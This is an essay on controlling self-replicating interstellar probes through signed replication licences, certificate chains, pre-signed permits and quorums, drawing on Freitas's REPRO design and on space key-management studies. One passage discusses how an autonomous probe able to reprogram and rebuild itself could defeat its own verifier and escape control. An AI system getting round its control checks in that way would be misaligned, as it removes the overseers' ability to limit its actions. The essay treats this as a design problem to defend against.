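# Delegating signing authority to distant self-replicating probes

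## Probes, signing keys and the delay between stars

A self-replicating probe is an uncrewed spacecraft that builds working copies of itself from local material. When it reaches a star, it mines asteroids or moons, sets up a factory, and launches the copies towards further stars, where they do the same. Many writers call such craft von Neumann probes, after John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked out the theory of self-copying machines. Nobody has built one. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein suggest partial replication as a first step, in which a probe would make about 70 percent of each copy's mass on site and bring the microchips and solar cells from home. Alex Ellery is more optimistic in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*. His engineering group at Carleton University in Canada has 3D-printed electric motors and hopes to make whole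 probes from asteroid material, though in 2022 it had not yet printed an active computing component.

The civilization that launches the first probes (the origin) may want some control over how many are ever built. It could design each probe so that its factory completes or activates a copy only with a replication licence, a signed message that permits that one copy. A request from Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, takes 4.2 years to reach Earth, and the answer takes another 4.2. From a thousand light-years away, the exchange takes two thousand years. Probes could wait for the answer, which would delay replication by an amount that matters more or less depending on how quickly they can build, or they could carry keys that sign on the origin's behalf. Somebody else may end up using those keys. The risk depends on how much power a key gives its holder and how easily a captured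 or malfunctioning probe could sign for copies of its own.

### Why limit the copying at all

The probes are cheap because they copy themselves. If every machine makes r copies per generation and keeps working, the population after i generations is (1 + r)^i. With two copies each, it triples every generation. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, uses this formula to plan a lunar workforce of about 1.5 million machines in 13 generations. For the Galaxy, Ellery gives a figure of 424 billion after 24 generations, which adds up the populations of all 24 generations; the formula alone gives 282 billion. Both numbers are on the order of the number of stars in the Milky Way.

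The same arithmetic led Carl Sagan and William Newman to argue in 1983 that no intelligent species would release such machines, since probes that never stopped copying would eventually consume most of the mass in the Galaxy. Ellery doubts that anyone would give up so useful a technology, and *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) includes both military scouting and curiosity among the motives for sending probes. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), a paper on why the Galaxy looks empty, takes a middle position, arguing that the danger is a reason for control and that a civilization could ban open-ended replication but allow bounded replication.

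Several ways of limiting replication need no cryptography. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben proposed controlling machines on the Moon by withholding salt, since the machines need sodium and chlorine, which are scarce there, and Earth can stop the shipments. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) describe a "broadcast architecture", in which the machines carry no blueprint and a transmitter sends them their building instructions. Neither method suits a probe at another star. The probe would use local materials, so Earth could not limit it by withholding supplies. Ellery accepts that, of the lunar safeguards, only error-correcting codes in the machines' memory would carry over to an interstellar probe. A broadcast could in principle cross the distance, but it would arrive years or centuries out of date, and the sender could not see what the receivers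 were building.

Ellery proposes a counter modelled on telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten each time a cell divides. Each probe has a tail of blank memory cells and physically loses one before every copying, so the count falls by one per generation and the line ends at zero. This needs no contact with the origin. However, a probe allowed two copies per generation needs a second counter to limit them, and if that counter jams, copying continues unchecked, as in cancer. A probe also cannot verify that another probe's tail is genuine, whereas it could check a signed licence for itself.

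### Signatures, and who has to keep a secret

A digital signature is a number attached to a message. The signer produces it with a private key, which is a secret number, and anyone can check it using only the matching public key, which can be shared openly. If anyone alters the message, the check fails.

RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows how this works with small numbers. Let the public key be the pair 33 and 3, and the private key 7. To sign the number 4 (in practice, a fixed-length digest of a longer message), raise it to the seventh power and keep the remainder after dividing by 33. Since 4^7 is 16,384, the remainder is 16, which is the signature. Anyone can check it using only the public key, because 16^3 is 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33, matching the original message. A forger could work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 and 11. That is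 easy here, but RSA depends on factoring being impractical for numbers hundreds of digits long. A large quantum computer would make it practical, so a fleet meant to last for millennia would need another scheme, which would have to stay secure for far longer than any scheme has been tested. Every signature scheme, though, uses a secret key for signing and a public key for checking.

*Controlling a Minefield* (2008), a post on a personal blog, applies this division to naval mines. Each mine stores the commander's public key. The commander signs an order together with a timestamp, and a mine checks the signature before acting on the order. An enemy who captures and dismantles a mine finds only the public key, which was never secret. The post also describes a simpler scheme, in which a mine stores the product of two large primes and acts on a command from anyone who transmits the primes. This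 works only once per command, because transmitting the primes reveals them. Signing an order does not reveal the private key, so the commander can keep using it, and the timestamp distinguishes a new order from a recording of an old one. Replication licences would similarly need to name one particular copy, because otherwise a single licence could be used for a hundred.

A device that only checks signatures, as the mines do, doesn't need to hold a secret, though it does need protection against someone replacing its stored public key. A probe that licenses its own copies has to sign. Like any device that makes signatures, it must contain the private key or have some way of using it, and whoever takes it apart may get the key.

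### Probe A and Probe B

Suppose the origin keeps a private key, the root key, at home and writes the matching public key into every probe's verifier before launch. The verifier is the part of a probe that checks permissions before the factory builds a copy or switches one on. Probe A also carries a signing module, a sealed component that holds A's own private key and signs only what its rules allow. That key gets its authority only from a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key may be used for certain things within stated limits. The origin uses the root key to sign a certificate for A's public key, allowing, for example, two copies and ten further generations. This makes A's key a delegated key, also called an intermediate key.

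Probe A reaches a star and builds Probe B. When B's signing module first powers up, it generates its own key pair and gives out only the public half. A then signs a certificate that names B's public key and sets B's limits, perhaps two copies and nine further generations. B's module makes the key because if A made it, A would hold a copy, and anyone who later captured A could sign as B. If each probe instead gave its offspring a copy of its own key, then after a few generations anyone who captured one probe could sign as any probe in the fleet.

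B's licence lets A's factory switch B on, and its certificate lets B sign for its own copies. A could issue only the licence, in which case B would explore its star but leave no descendants.

B flies on and builds Probe C. B signs a licence for C and presents it with A's certificate and its own. These two certificates form a certificate chain, in which the root key signed A's certificate and the key named in A's certificate signed B's. The verifier checks each link in order before C can start.

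1. The verifier reads the root public key from permanent memory. This is the only thing it accepts without proof.
2. With the root public key, it checks the signature on A's certificate. If the signature fits, the verifier accepts A's public key and notes A's limits.
3. With A's public key, it checks the signature on B's certificate. It also confirms that A had the right to certify other probes, and that B's limits lie inside A's.
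4. With B's public key, it checks the licence, and confirms that the licence names C and falls within B's limits.

If any step fails, C stays off. The procedure requires no message to the origin, which may be centuries away by radio and may no longer exist.

The verifier can enforce the generation limit by checking the length of the chain. It can't enforce the limit of two copies this way, because a licence for C looks the same whether it is B's second or B's two-hundredth. That limit holds only if B's signing module counts the licences it signs and stops after two.

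All this takes almost no memory or computation on present-day chips, but it would be demanding on the hardware that Ellery thinks a machine could make from lunar rock. Ellery proposes magnetic core memory, the technology of the Apollo guidance computer, at about a million bits per cubic metre. A compact modern certificate needs fewer than 800 bits for its key and signature, so a chain of 24 would fit in about 20 litres. With ML-DSA, a current standard meant to withstand quantum computers, the same chain would fill about 700 litres. Ellery's machines also compute with analogue neural networks, which are poorly suited to the exact arithmetic that signatures require. A probe that signs probably has to make microchips or bring them.

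### How a bad probe could go on copying

Someone might capture B, or B might suffer a mutation, an unintended change in hardware or software that its copies can inherit. In either case, there are three different ways B could produce copies that the origin never meant to allow.

One way to misuse the key is to leave the signing module sealed and have B's main computer send it requests that its rules permit. The resulting signatures are genuine, so every verifier will accept them. The module's rules still limit the damage, and so does having only one such module, in one place.

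Extraction, which means getting the private key out in a form that works outside the module, is worse because the module's rules and any counter inside it no longer apply. The holder can load the key into a thousand machines or radio it to another star. The only limits that still hold are those verifiers can check from the certificates, such as the number of generations left. The origin could revoke the key by announcing that it should no longer count, but the announcement would be sent after the stolen key and could travel no faster.

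B could also leave the key alone and use its factory and blueprint to build copies without the verifier. A signature can't prevent this, because it affects only machines that check it. The forum post *Keeping self-replicating nanobots in check* warns that this might happen by accident, if a large mutation disabled the checking in a machine but left replication working. One remedy suggested in the discussion below the post is to make the meaning of each byte of the instructions depend on a checksum of the bytes before it, so that a machine that skipped the check would read gibberish. Guidelines that Freitas and Merkle helped to draft for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, similarly recommend encrypting the blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it. These measures look good against accidents but do little against a captor, because a probe that builds from an encrypted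 blueprint must be able to decrypt it, and whoever controls the probe can decrypt it too.

Ellery and Eiben recommend several layers of safeguards against runaway copying, none of them sufficient alone. They also warn that "partial control is more dangerous than no control", because it creates an illusion, but that warning concerns attempts to steer how machines learn and evolve. A licence could still be one of the layers, but only if honest probes have something that an unlicensed copy needs, such as microchips from home, or have the means to destroy it. An unlicensed copy cannot pass an honest verifier, so the rest of the fleet can identify which machines to refuse. If honest probes have neither, a captor with a factory can ignore the whole system.

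Copies that check nothing are a problem for physical defences. A copy signed with a misused or extracted key is different, because honest probes will accept it as one of their own. Key design can address both misuse of a key in place and its extraction, and the cases below concern these two failures.

### The nearest precedents

Searches of the web and preprints turned up no published design for signed replication licences, though a patent may exist. The Foresight guidelines come closest in the older literature. They recommend encrypted blueprints, audit trails, built-in termination dates and devices that need broadcast transmissions to replicate. Freitas and Merkle distinguish an external veto, in which an outside signal shuts down a replicator, from an embedded veto, which is an automatic switch inside the replicator. A verifier would be an embedded veto that takes instructions indirectly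 from outside. Neither the guidelines nor this classification includes a chain of keys.

The nanobot post's scheme is closer in structure. No machine copies its own building instructions; each downloads them from a "master" one level up, which cannot make another master. Authority passes only downwards, as in a certificate chain. One commenter objected that this merely moves the problem up a level, to runaway or mutated controllers. The objection applies equally to delegated keys: if A goes bad, everything A certifies may go bad too. The post's author replied that machines near the top would be few and large, and so easier to control or destroy, but that doesn't help when they are light-years apart.

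*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, is the most recent related proposal. Every departing probe would carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, which would remain the strongest power in whatever colony the probe founds and would block any launch that lacked a copy of itself. The essay argues that policing from a distant capital fails because news of an offence arrives too late. A footnote credits Kevin Kohler with the observation that historical empires held together with message delays of up to about three months; the delay to Proxima Centauri is about seventeen times longer. A nightwatchman could forcibly stop copies that perform no checks. But it is also supposed to accept policy updates from distant "legitimate authorities", and the essay doesn't specify how it would recognise them. Signatures are the obvious means, but they again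 raise the question of who holds the keys. Forethought also worries that one bug shared by identical nightwatchmen would endanger every colony, a weakness that identical signing modules would share.

Nobody has run the whole scheme, so evidence has to come from systems that resemble parts of it. Robert Freitas's 1980 design for a self-reproducing probe gives build times to compare with the years of waiting, and plans for a network joining Earth, the Moon and Mars show how message delays of minutes affect a signing authority. On ordinary computers, certificates already pass authority from one machine to another, and some keys can safely sign only a fixed number of times, a limit that a verifier cannot enforce by itself. Other evidence comes from failures, including delegated certificates that were used to sign more than anyone intended, keys that attackers extracted from captured hardware,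 and keys that random faults exposed. These failures are better evidence than thought experiments because they happened to real devices, often ones whose designers had expected an attack. They are still imperfect evidence, because most involve attackers who had months or years, while a probe's captor might have centuries before anyone at the origin could learn that the probe was lost.

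## Freitas's self-reproducing probe and the cost of waiting for a signature

How much a probe loses by asking home before every copy depends on how long a copy takes to build. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) presents the first engineering design detailed enough to estimate that time. Freitas started from Project Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society study of an uncrewed fusion-powered craft that would fly past Barnard's Star, about six light-years away. Freitas's version, REPRO, has to stop at its destination and carry the beginnings of a factory, so it weighs about 200 times as much as Daedalus. Nearly all of its 10.7 million tonnes at launch is fuel. Its engines burn for 4 years to reach about 12 percent of the speed of light, then it coasts for 43 years and brakes for about 4 more.

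At the target star, REPRO goes into orbit around a small moon of a gas giant and lands a 443-tonne package, SEED. SEED mines the moon and builds more machines like the ones it brought, and over 500 years it grows into a factory of 346,000 tonnes. The factory takes another 500 years to build one new REPRO, while floating plants in the gas giant's atmosphere collect the fuel. Freitas calculates that SEED would need 390,000 years to build a probe without first growing into a factory.

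Other writers quote different copying times for this design. Freitas and Merkle give 53.7 years, which is how long the seed takes to double its mass. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a paper on how a civilization could spread between galaxies, gives 500 years, the interval between probes once the factory is running. A newly arrived probe has no factory, so its generation time, from arrival to first finished copy, is 1,000 years. Freitas thinks a well-maintained factory might last 5,000 years and produce nine probes.

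Nothing in the design requires permission to copy. It does include two things that a licensing system could use. The computers send status reports home, and one of the thirteen kinds of robot, the Verifier, samples ore, chemicals and parts to see that they meet specifications. (These robots check workmanship. They have nothing to do with the kind of verifier that checks signatures.)

A probe could be far smaller than Freitas's, and probably far quicker. Armstrong and Sandberg treat his seed, which they round to 500 tonnes, as an upper limit, and settle on a 30-gram replicator, including its AI and manipulator arms. Their model is the acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and still grow into a tree that makes more acorns. The replicator would travel at between 50 and 99 percent of the speed of light, depending on the rocket that slows it down at its destination. Armstrong and Sandberg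 don't say how long it would take to copy itself. Their nearest figure is five years for each cycle of mining, processing and placing material when turning Mercury into solar collectors. The one-year copying time for the fast probe in the calculations below is an assumption, but engineers who designed a self-copying lunar factory in 1980 picked the same trial figure for a 100-tonne seed.

### What an answer from home costs

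Suppose a probe finishes a copy, sends a report home, and switches the copy on only when a signed licence comes back. At d light-years from home, the report and the licence each take d years to arrive, so a generation of T years becomes T + 2d years.

| Time to build a copy (T) | Total at 10 light-years | Total at 1,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years (REPRO's first copy) | 1,020 years | 3,000 years |
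| 500 years (REPRO's later copies) | 520 years | 2,500 years |
| 1 year (assumed fast probe) | 21 years | 2,001 years |

Ten light-years from home, waiting for a signature adds only 4 percent to REPRO's 500 years, but it makes the fast probe take 21 times as long. At a thousand light-years, REPRO's later copies take five times as long, and the fast probe's take two thousand times as long. At that distance, a factory that stood idle until each answer arrived would produce only one licensed probe in its 5,000 years, instead of nine.

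The comparison is a little unfair to the fast probe because it leaves out flight time. At REPRO's speed, a hop of 10 light-years takes 83 years, so a probe that builds in one year needs 84 years per hop. At 10 light-years from home, the 20-year wait for a signature raises that to 104.

The waits add up, and each is longer than the last because each hop takes the probes further from home. If the hops are h light-years long, the waits are 2h, 4h, 6h years and so on, and they total about D²/h years by the time the probes are D light-years away. With hops of 10 light-years, a line of probes that gets to 1,000 light-years has spent about 100,000 years waiting. Without the waits, REPRO and its descendants would have needed about 107,000 years, so the trip takes nearly twice as long. Fast builders flying at the same speed would have needed about 8,400 years, so their trip takes about thirteen times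 as long. Even for slow builders, the waits are a small part of the trip only near home. Over 50,000 light-years, roughly the radius of the Galaxy's disc, the waits come to 250 million years, while REPRO's descendants could cover the distance in 5.4 million years without them.

Since the total depends on the length of the hops, one remedy is to take fewer of them. Armstrong and Sandberg would launch probes straight from the home system to distant galaxies, and each arrival would then launch probes at every star around it. Two or three generations would reach nearly every star, which they say makes the enterprise easier to control centrally. The origin could inspect and sign every probe in the first wave before it left. But nearly all the copying happens later, when a 30-gram machine millions of light-years from home has to license roughly a hundred billion copies. The certificate chains would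 be very short, but a single stolen key could let an attacker license probes throughout a galaxy.

Another remedy is for the factory to send its request when it starts work instead of when it finishes. The wait for an answer then overlaps with construction, and the generation lasts for T or 2d, whichever is longer. REPRO's first copy would not be delayed anywhere within 500 light-years of home. The factory can also send new requests before earlier ones are answered. Freitas notes that a seed left to grow for 1,000 years instead of 500 would become a factory that makes three probes every two years. If such a factory, a thousand light-years out, sent a request with each probe it started, the first answer would arrive after 2,000 years and the rest would follow at the rate of the requests. By then about 3,000 finished probes would have accumulated, kept switched off only by their verifiers.

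If a probe asks for a signature before it builds a copy, the origin has to approve the copy without inspecting it. An origin willing to do that doesn't need to wait for the request.

### Permits signed in advance

Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, surveys the law and politics that would apply to missions to other stars, and concludes that communication delays "may inevitably require some degree of autonomy for decision-making". This is only weak support for putting signing keys on probes, because a probe can choose where to land, what to mine and when to build without being able to sign anything. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which Haqq-Misra quotes, obliges governments to give private space activities "authorization and continuing supervision". Delay makes continuing supervision difficult, but a government or an origin can still authorize a mission before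 launch.

In the simplest version, the origin uses its root key at home to sign a huge stock of numbered permits, each allowing one copy, and loads them into the first probes. Each probe passes part of its stock to its offspring. A verifier can check any permit with the root public key alone, so the scheme needs no delegated keys or certificate chains.

The stock would have to be large. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) estimates that exploring the Galaxy takes about one replication per star, or 100 billion, to within a factor of ten. Wiley uses the number to argue that runaway mutation is unlikely. Compact modern signatures are commonly 64 bytes, so 100 billion of them would fill 6.4 terabytes. The smallest version of ML-DSA, the quantum-resistant standard, uses 2,420 bytes per signature, which would raise the total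 to 242 terabytes. The text of the permits would add a little more.

The signatures would have been a serious load with 1980 technology. Each REPRO seed carries six memory caches, each holding a full description of the probe and its factory in about 9 trillion bits, or 1.1 terabytes. Freitas assumes magnetic disks, drums or tapes that store a billion bits per kilogram. At that density the compact signatures would weigh 51 tonnes and the ML-DSA ones more than 1,900 tonnes, over four times the mass of the seed. Armstrong and Sandberg think it plausible that storage could become as dense as DNA. The 242 terabytes of ML-DSA signatures would then weigh about two micrograms, so lack of storage space is a poor reason to give a probe a signing key.

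Permits also have a security advantage. Like the naval mines, a probe carrying permits contains no signing secret, so a captor who takes it apart gets the unused permits but cannot make new ones.

A permit cannot refer to anything that happens after the origin signs it. Probe B's public key does not exist until B powers up, so the origin cannot include it in a permit signed centuries earlier. Making the keys at the origin would not help, because the parent probes would have to carry the private keys, and a captor could find them there. A permit can therefore allow copy number 48,000,000,001 to exist, but it cannot give that copy an identity that other probes can check.

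Inspection is limited in a similar way. The origin has the blueprint and the software when it signs, so a permit can include a digest of both, and a verifier can refuse a copy whose files don't match. But only something at the site can check whether the factory followed the blueprint, and a permit signed in advance is valid even if it didn't.

A permit is a string of bits that anyone can copy, so it could be used more than once. A verifier can list the permits it has accepted and refuse repeats, which protects a single factory. But if a captor sends the same permit to two factories a thousand light-years apart, it will look unused at both, and comparing their lists will take at least a thousand years. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, faced much the same problem when they simulated probes spreading through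 as many as 200,000 stars. To keep two probes from choosing the same star, they gave every probe instant knowledge of every other probe's past and planned stops. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic because information cannot travel faster than light. An instantly shared register of used permits would require the same faster-than-light communication.

The origin could make permits harder to reuse by naming a star from a catalogue in each one and making it valid for only one copy there. Every attempt to use a permit would then have to happen inside a single planetary system, where a local register could catch a repeat within hours. Permits for stars that turn out to have nothing worth mining would be wasted. The scheme also fails against a captor who controls the whole system and could erase the register or feed the verifier a false view of the sky so that it accepts permits meant for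 other stars.

### Permits sent as a stream

The origin could transmit the permits star by star, each valid for a limited period, instead of loading them before launch. If it starts early enough, a permit is already arriving when the probe reaches the star, so the probe doesn't have to wait. Freitas estimates that exploring the Galaxy would take about ten million years, and 100 billion ML-DSA signatures spread over that period would average only about six bits per second. The difficulty would be aiming a strong enough signal at so many stars for so long.

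If the origin sends permits in a stream instead of preloading a stock, it can stop sending them when it hears that a region has gone wrong. Once the last permits expire, the honest factories there build nothing more. This is slow because, at a thousand light-years, a fault has two thousand years to spread before the permits stop arriving. Expiry dates also depend on the probe's clock, which a captor might set back to reuse old permits.

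The stream also has to last for the whole expansion. Wiley counts self-replicating probes' ability to carry on after the society that launched them has died as a strength, but probes that depend on a stream would stop copying soon after the last transmission reached them. That might suit a civilization that mainly fears runaway copying, but one that wants the Galaxy explored whatever happens at home would do better to load the permits in advance or hand out keys.

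### Withholding the plans instead of the permission

The broadcast architecture goes further than a stream of permits by transmitting the building instructions themselves. One central computer directs many simple constructors, which in the extreme case, Freitas and Merkle write, need no onboard computing or data storage. They compare this to a living cell, in which the nucleus sends out messenger molecules and as many as ten million ribosomes build proteins from them. They call the architecture "inherently safe" because a constructor can work only while it receives instructions.

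This is a stronger brake than a permit, because bypassing a verifier would not give a constructor the plans it lacks.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports that a 1980 NASA summer study team asked whether anyone could design an internal mechanism that lets an outsider interrupt a self-replicating machine, and that the machine cannot get around by reprogramming or rebuilding itself. The team reached no firm answer. It concluded that a machine would probably need at least four abilities to escape such control: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs, and altering its own hardware. The team didn't know whether all four would be enough.

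REPRO comes uncomfortably close to having all four. Its robots inspect its products and rearrange its components. Daedalus's computers already had to vary the goals in their own software and manage what Freitas calls "lateral thinking and intuition", and REPRO's are at least ten times as complicated. A probe that must run a factory for a thousand years without help may need these abilities, but they might also let it defeat its own verifier. Any licensing system for autonomous probes would have to be secure against the probe itself as well as against a captor.

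Constructors that carry no plans avoid that problem. Bandwidth would not rule them out at another star, since sending REPRO's 9-trillion-bit description over 500 years would take only about 570 bits per second. Delay is still an obstacle, because REPRO has to pick a suitable moon, find ore and deal with breakdowns, and instructions from home arrive out of date. A probe that can do all that by itself needs a capable computer with plenty of memory, so it can also store the broadcast. A captor can record the broadcast too, and once it has a full set of plans it never has to listen to the origin again. A recorded permit would be much less useful to a captor if it named only one star.

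The origin could put a transmitter at every star to direct the constructors nearby, but it would still be delegating its authority, in the form of plans instead of a key. Freitas and Merkle say that their scheme is most clearly safe when the central computer is large and under direct human control. That might be feasible inside the solar system, where signals take hours at most. At another star, the transmitter would control everything built nearby, and the origin could not supervise it.

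Because of the delay, the origin cannot inspect copies in time, but it can still give permission in advance. If it only wants to cap the number of copies, permits that each name a star might be enough. It needs delegated keys if it wants a local machine to examine each finished copy, confirm the public key that the copy has just generated, and certify both in a form that distant probes can check.

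## An Earth, Moon and Mars network with one signing authority or several

Space engineers already face a milder version of the problem. A signal can take more than 20 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, and every 26 months the Sun blocks the line of sight for two weeks. A spacecraft at Mars that receives a signed message can check the signature, but it cannot tell whether someone has stolen the sender's key since the last update from Earth. The authority that reports stolen keys can stay on Earth, or engineers can give part of its work to machines elsewhere.

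*KEYSPACE* (Smailes, Birnbach and colleagues, 2024) simulates both arrangements. The figures below come from the revised version of the study, which limits each link to 100 megabits per second. In it, 66 satellites circle Earth in orbits like those of the Iridium phone network, above 256 ground stations. Mars has 66 satellites and 12 stations, and the Moon has 8 satellites and 12 stations. Three large antennas on Earth connect to relay satellites at the Moon and Mars, which regularly pass out of contact. Every ground station sends a signed message to every other, and the study measures how much time the certificate check adds.

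In the standard online check, the recipient asks an authority whether the sender's certificate is still valid, then waits for the answer. The study also tested two common alternatives, and all three methods were faster with a subordinate authority in each part of the network.

| How the recipient learns that a certificate is valid | Mean added delay, one authority on Earth | Mean added delay, regional authorities |
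|---|---|---|
| Recipient asks an authority (standard online check) | 115.8 seconds | 4.85 seconds |
| Sender gets a signed confirmation and attaches it | 211.0 seconds | 7.12 seconds |
| Recipient fetches a list of revoked certificates | 118.4 seconds | 24.3 seconds |

These averages understate the benefit to anyone away from Earth, because about five in six messages go from one station on Earth to another. If the check delayed those messages by about 6 seconds each, as it did when the group simulated Earth's network alone, then under the single authority it delayed the others by about 11 minutes each. Smailes and colleagues call a single authority infeasible between planets, which seems too strong, since every message in their test of it eventually arrived and they accept that high-security users may prefer central control despite the delay.

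The simulation covers checking certificates, but not building or authorizing machines. The root authority on Earth announces each new, changed or revoked certificate to the regional authorities, which use the announcements to answer questions about certificates. The results show that keeping up-to-date records nearby helps, but they provide little evidence about whether keeping a signing key nearby is safe.

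The attacker in the study has stolen one user's private key and controls at least one satellite, so it can send messages that pass as that user's. The study measures how long after a revocation every node in a region is safe from those messages. With regional authorities and the standard check, the average is minus 104.5 seconds. It is negative because the revocation often reaches a distant region before the attacker's messages do. The worst case is 1,439 seconds, or 24 minutes, and nearly all of that is the time light takes to travel between planets. If the attacker jams the relays so that half of all transmissions fail, the worst case rises to an hour and 48 minutes, or to about an hour if the relays discard messages signed with revoked keys. These times don't include how long it takes someone to notice the theft, and they assume the stolen key belongs to an ordinary user. A thief with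 a regional authority's key could tell every node in the region that a revoked certificate was still good.

### Sending keys out ahead of need

A node that relies on a regional authority still has to send it a question and wait for an answer. *Architecture for Delay-Tolerant Key Administration* (Burleigh, Horres and colleagues, 2018), a proposal from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and Boeing, would avoid this exchange by giving every node the other nodes' public keys before it needs them. Each key has an effective time, and the receiver checks a message with whichever of the sender's keys had most recently taken effect when the message was created. A node can therefore announce next year's key this year. The proposal was a draft for an Internet standard and expired in 2019, but JPL built a version into ION, its software for space networks, and ION's *dtka* manual page describes the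 same method.

A new node's first key is the hardest to handle. Someone has to deliver it by a physically secure method, such as a USB stick, to the key agents, which are the machines that publish the keys. A person also has to verify it. If that is impossible, a node that the agents already trust can sign the new node's key. After that, the new node signs each new key with its current one.

Vouching resembles Probe A's certification of Probe B. But in the JPL and Boeing scheme, the newcomer's key counts only after the agents have published it, whereas B can start work as soon as A has signed. If the agents were at the origin, each new probe would again have to wait for an answer from there.

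Announcing keys early would also make a captured probe more valuable. A probe a thousand light-years away would need about two thousand years to publish a key through agents at home, so it would have to generate its keys that far ahead and guard the private halves all that time. Anyone who captured it would get two thousand years' worth of future keys along with the current one.

### Five agents out of eight

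The scheme uses several agents so that no single machine can publish a false key. The agents collect requests, agree on a list of changes, and send it to every node as a bulletin. With the default settings in ION's *tcarc*, they compile a bulletin every hour and allow 60 seconds for differences between their clocks.

The agents split each bulletin into blocks, with some redundancy in case a few go missing, and each agent signs the blocks it sends. In the draft's example, eight agents each send three of the eight blocks. A node reassembles the bulletin and compares it with a digest. If they don't match, the node tries leaving out each agent's blocks in turn. If the bulletin matches without one agent's blocks, the node can presume that agent is compromised.

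Burleigh and colleagues say that a node in this example needs blocks from at least five agents, but their table of assignments doesn't support this. Agents 1, 4 and 7 hold all eight blocks between them. Any five agents hold at least seven blocks, which may be where the number came from. Unless nodes also count the agents, three dishonest agents could publish a complete false bulletin. NASA's catalogue entry for the prototype, *DTKA, a Prototype Implementation of Delay-Tolerant Security Key Distribution*, claims only that an attacker can't fool the system by subverting one agent or, in most configurations, two. To require five approvals for each copy, a fleet would need verifiers that count five valid signatures.

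The agents also need reliable links and must be less than one light-second apart. The Moon is about 1.3 light-seconds from Earth, so it is already too far away.

*DTN Key Management in a Security Context Agnostic Way*, a European Space Agency paper by Würbs, Baumgärtner and Wallum (2025), objects that setting up several spacecraft as central nodes could be slow and very expensive. Its design, meant for fewer than 100 nodes, also sends keys out early but has one central authority for each group of users. This is cheaper, but an attacker has to subvert only one machine.

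### A quorum of probes

If several machines (a quorum) had to approve each copy, a captor could not license copies with one stolen key. The one-second limit suits a system that publishes every hour, and it need not apply here. A factory that takes a year to build a copy can wait a few hours for signatures, so the quorum's members could be spread across the moons and asteroids of one planetary system. They would be close enough to send robots to inspect the copy, but they might also be close enough for one captor to seize them all.

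Members at neighbouring stars would be harder to capture together. If enough of them were within 10 light-years, asking for their approval would add about 20 years per generation, however far the probes were from home. Over a thousand light-years, in hops of 10, the waiting would total 2,000 years, compared with about 100,000 if every probe asked the origin. But members that far away would have to rely on a report from the factory, and a captured factory could send a false one. They might still help enforce a limit on the number of copies by counting how many they had approved at each star.

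A quorum also works best when its members fail independently, and sibling probes that share a design may not. Suppose each of eight members has a 1 percent chance of going bad. If they fail independently, the chance that five or more go bad is about five in a billion. Adding a one-in-a-thousand chance of a design flaw that affects all eight raises the overall risk to about one in a thousand, and more members of the same design would not reduce it.

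The JPL and Boeing scheme requires someone to load every agent's public key into every node at the start, after a physical check. Agents at a new star don't exist when the first probes launch, so an earlier probe, the parent they all share, would have to certify them. A captor that controlled the parent could build eight signing modules, certify them all, and have a quorum to itself. The origin could prevent this by sending modules of several designs, certified before launch, but the supply would eventually run out.

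The origin would also have to decide how many members must agree. Burleigh and colleagues designed their system so that one agent's refusal can't block a bulletin, which makes sense for a network that has to keep running. If runaway copying is a greater concern than a stalled fleet, the origin might require all eight signatures. Any working module could then stop a bad copy, but copying would end if even one module broke.

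### Issuing certificates in orbit

*Toward Space-Based Public Key Systems* (Yasmin, Esteves-Verissimo and Shoker, 2026) states that nobody yet operates a certificate authority in space. It proposes two ways to move some of a certificate authority's work into Earth orbit. They differ mainly in who holds the issuing key, the private key that signs new certificates.

In the space-ground scheme, each space agency's authority keeps its issuing key on the ground. A bridge authority, also on the ground, links the agencies so that one agency's satellites can trust another's. The only authority in orbit is a validation authority, which tells satellites whether a certificate is valid and can sign its answers. In the fully space-based scheme, an authority in orbit holds an issuing key that a ground authority has certified. It issues, renews and revokes certificates without contacting the ground each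 time.

The paper recommends much the same protection for both: secure hardware modules for the keys, strict access controls, and encrypted links. Someone who stole the orbiting issuing key could create certificates for satellites that don't exist. Someone who stole the validation key could not create certificates, but could tell satellites that a forged one was valid, and any satellite that left the checking to the validation authority would accept it. A probe can avoid this second danger by checking the whole chain itself.

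The fully space-based scheme also has to be available all the time, which may make its key harder to protect. Yasmin and colleagues estimate that constant contact with satellites in low orbit would take 10 to 25 satellites in higher orbits, and they suggest running replicas of the authority in several orbits. If the replicas all hold the same issuing key, an attacker could steal it from any of them. As a future improvement, Yasmin and colleagues suggest threshold signatures, which divide a key into shares so that a minimum number of satellites must cooperate to sign and no satellite ever holds the whole key. The result can be a single ordinary signature, which a probe could verify without counting signatures or knowing who the members were. The paper contains no formal security analysis and leaves the modelling of captured satellites to later work.

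An issuing key in orbit may not be worth the risk. Both schemes can check certificates in orbit. Checking with an authority in medium orbit takes about 60 milliseconds of signal time, compared with about 492 through a relay satellite and a ground station. The issuing key adds the ability to admit and renew satellites when the ground is out of reach. That matters little in Earth orbit, where a satellite might wait up to a day to pass over the right ground station, but it would matter a great deal at another star.

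Even the fully space-based scheme relies on Earth to identify each new satellite. Staff check the satellite's identity, and a ground authority issues it an initial certificate. Once in space, the satellite presents that certificate to the orbiting authority and receives the one it will use. A probe built at another star would have no initial certificate from Earth, so its parent probe would have to verify its identity as well as sign its certificate.

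### From seconds to decades

Local checking would still be fast at another star, and the time it saves would grow from minutes to centuries. However, a regional authority's answers are only as current as its last news from home. That news is normally less than half an hour old at Mars, but it would be a thousand years old at a distance of a thousand light-years, so the authority's quick answers could be badly wrong.

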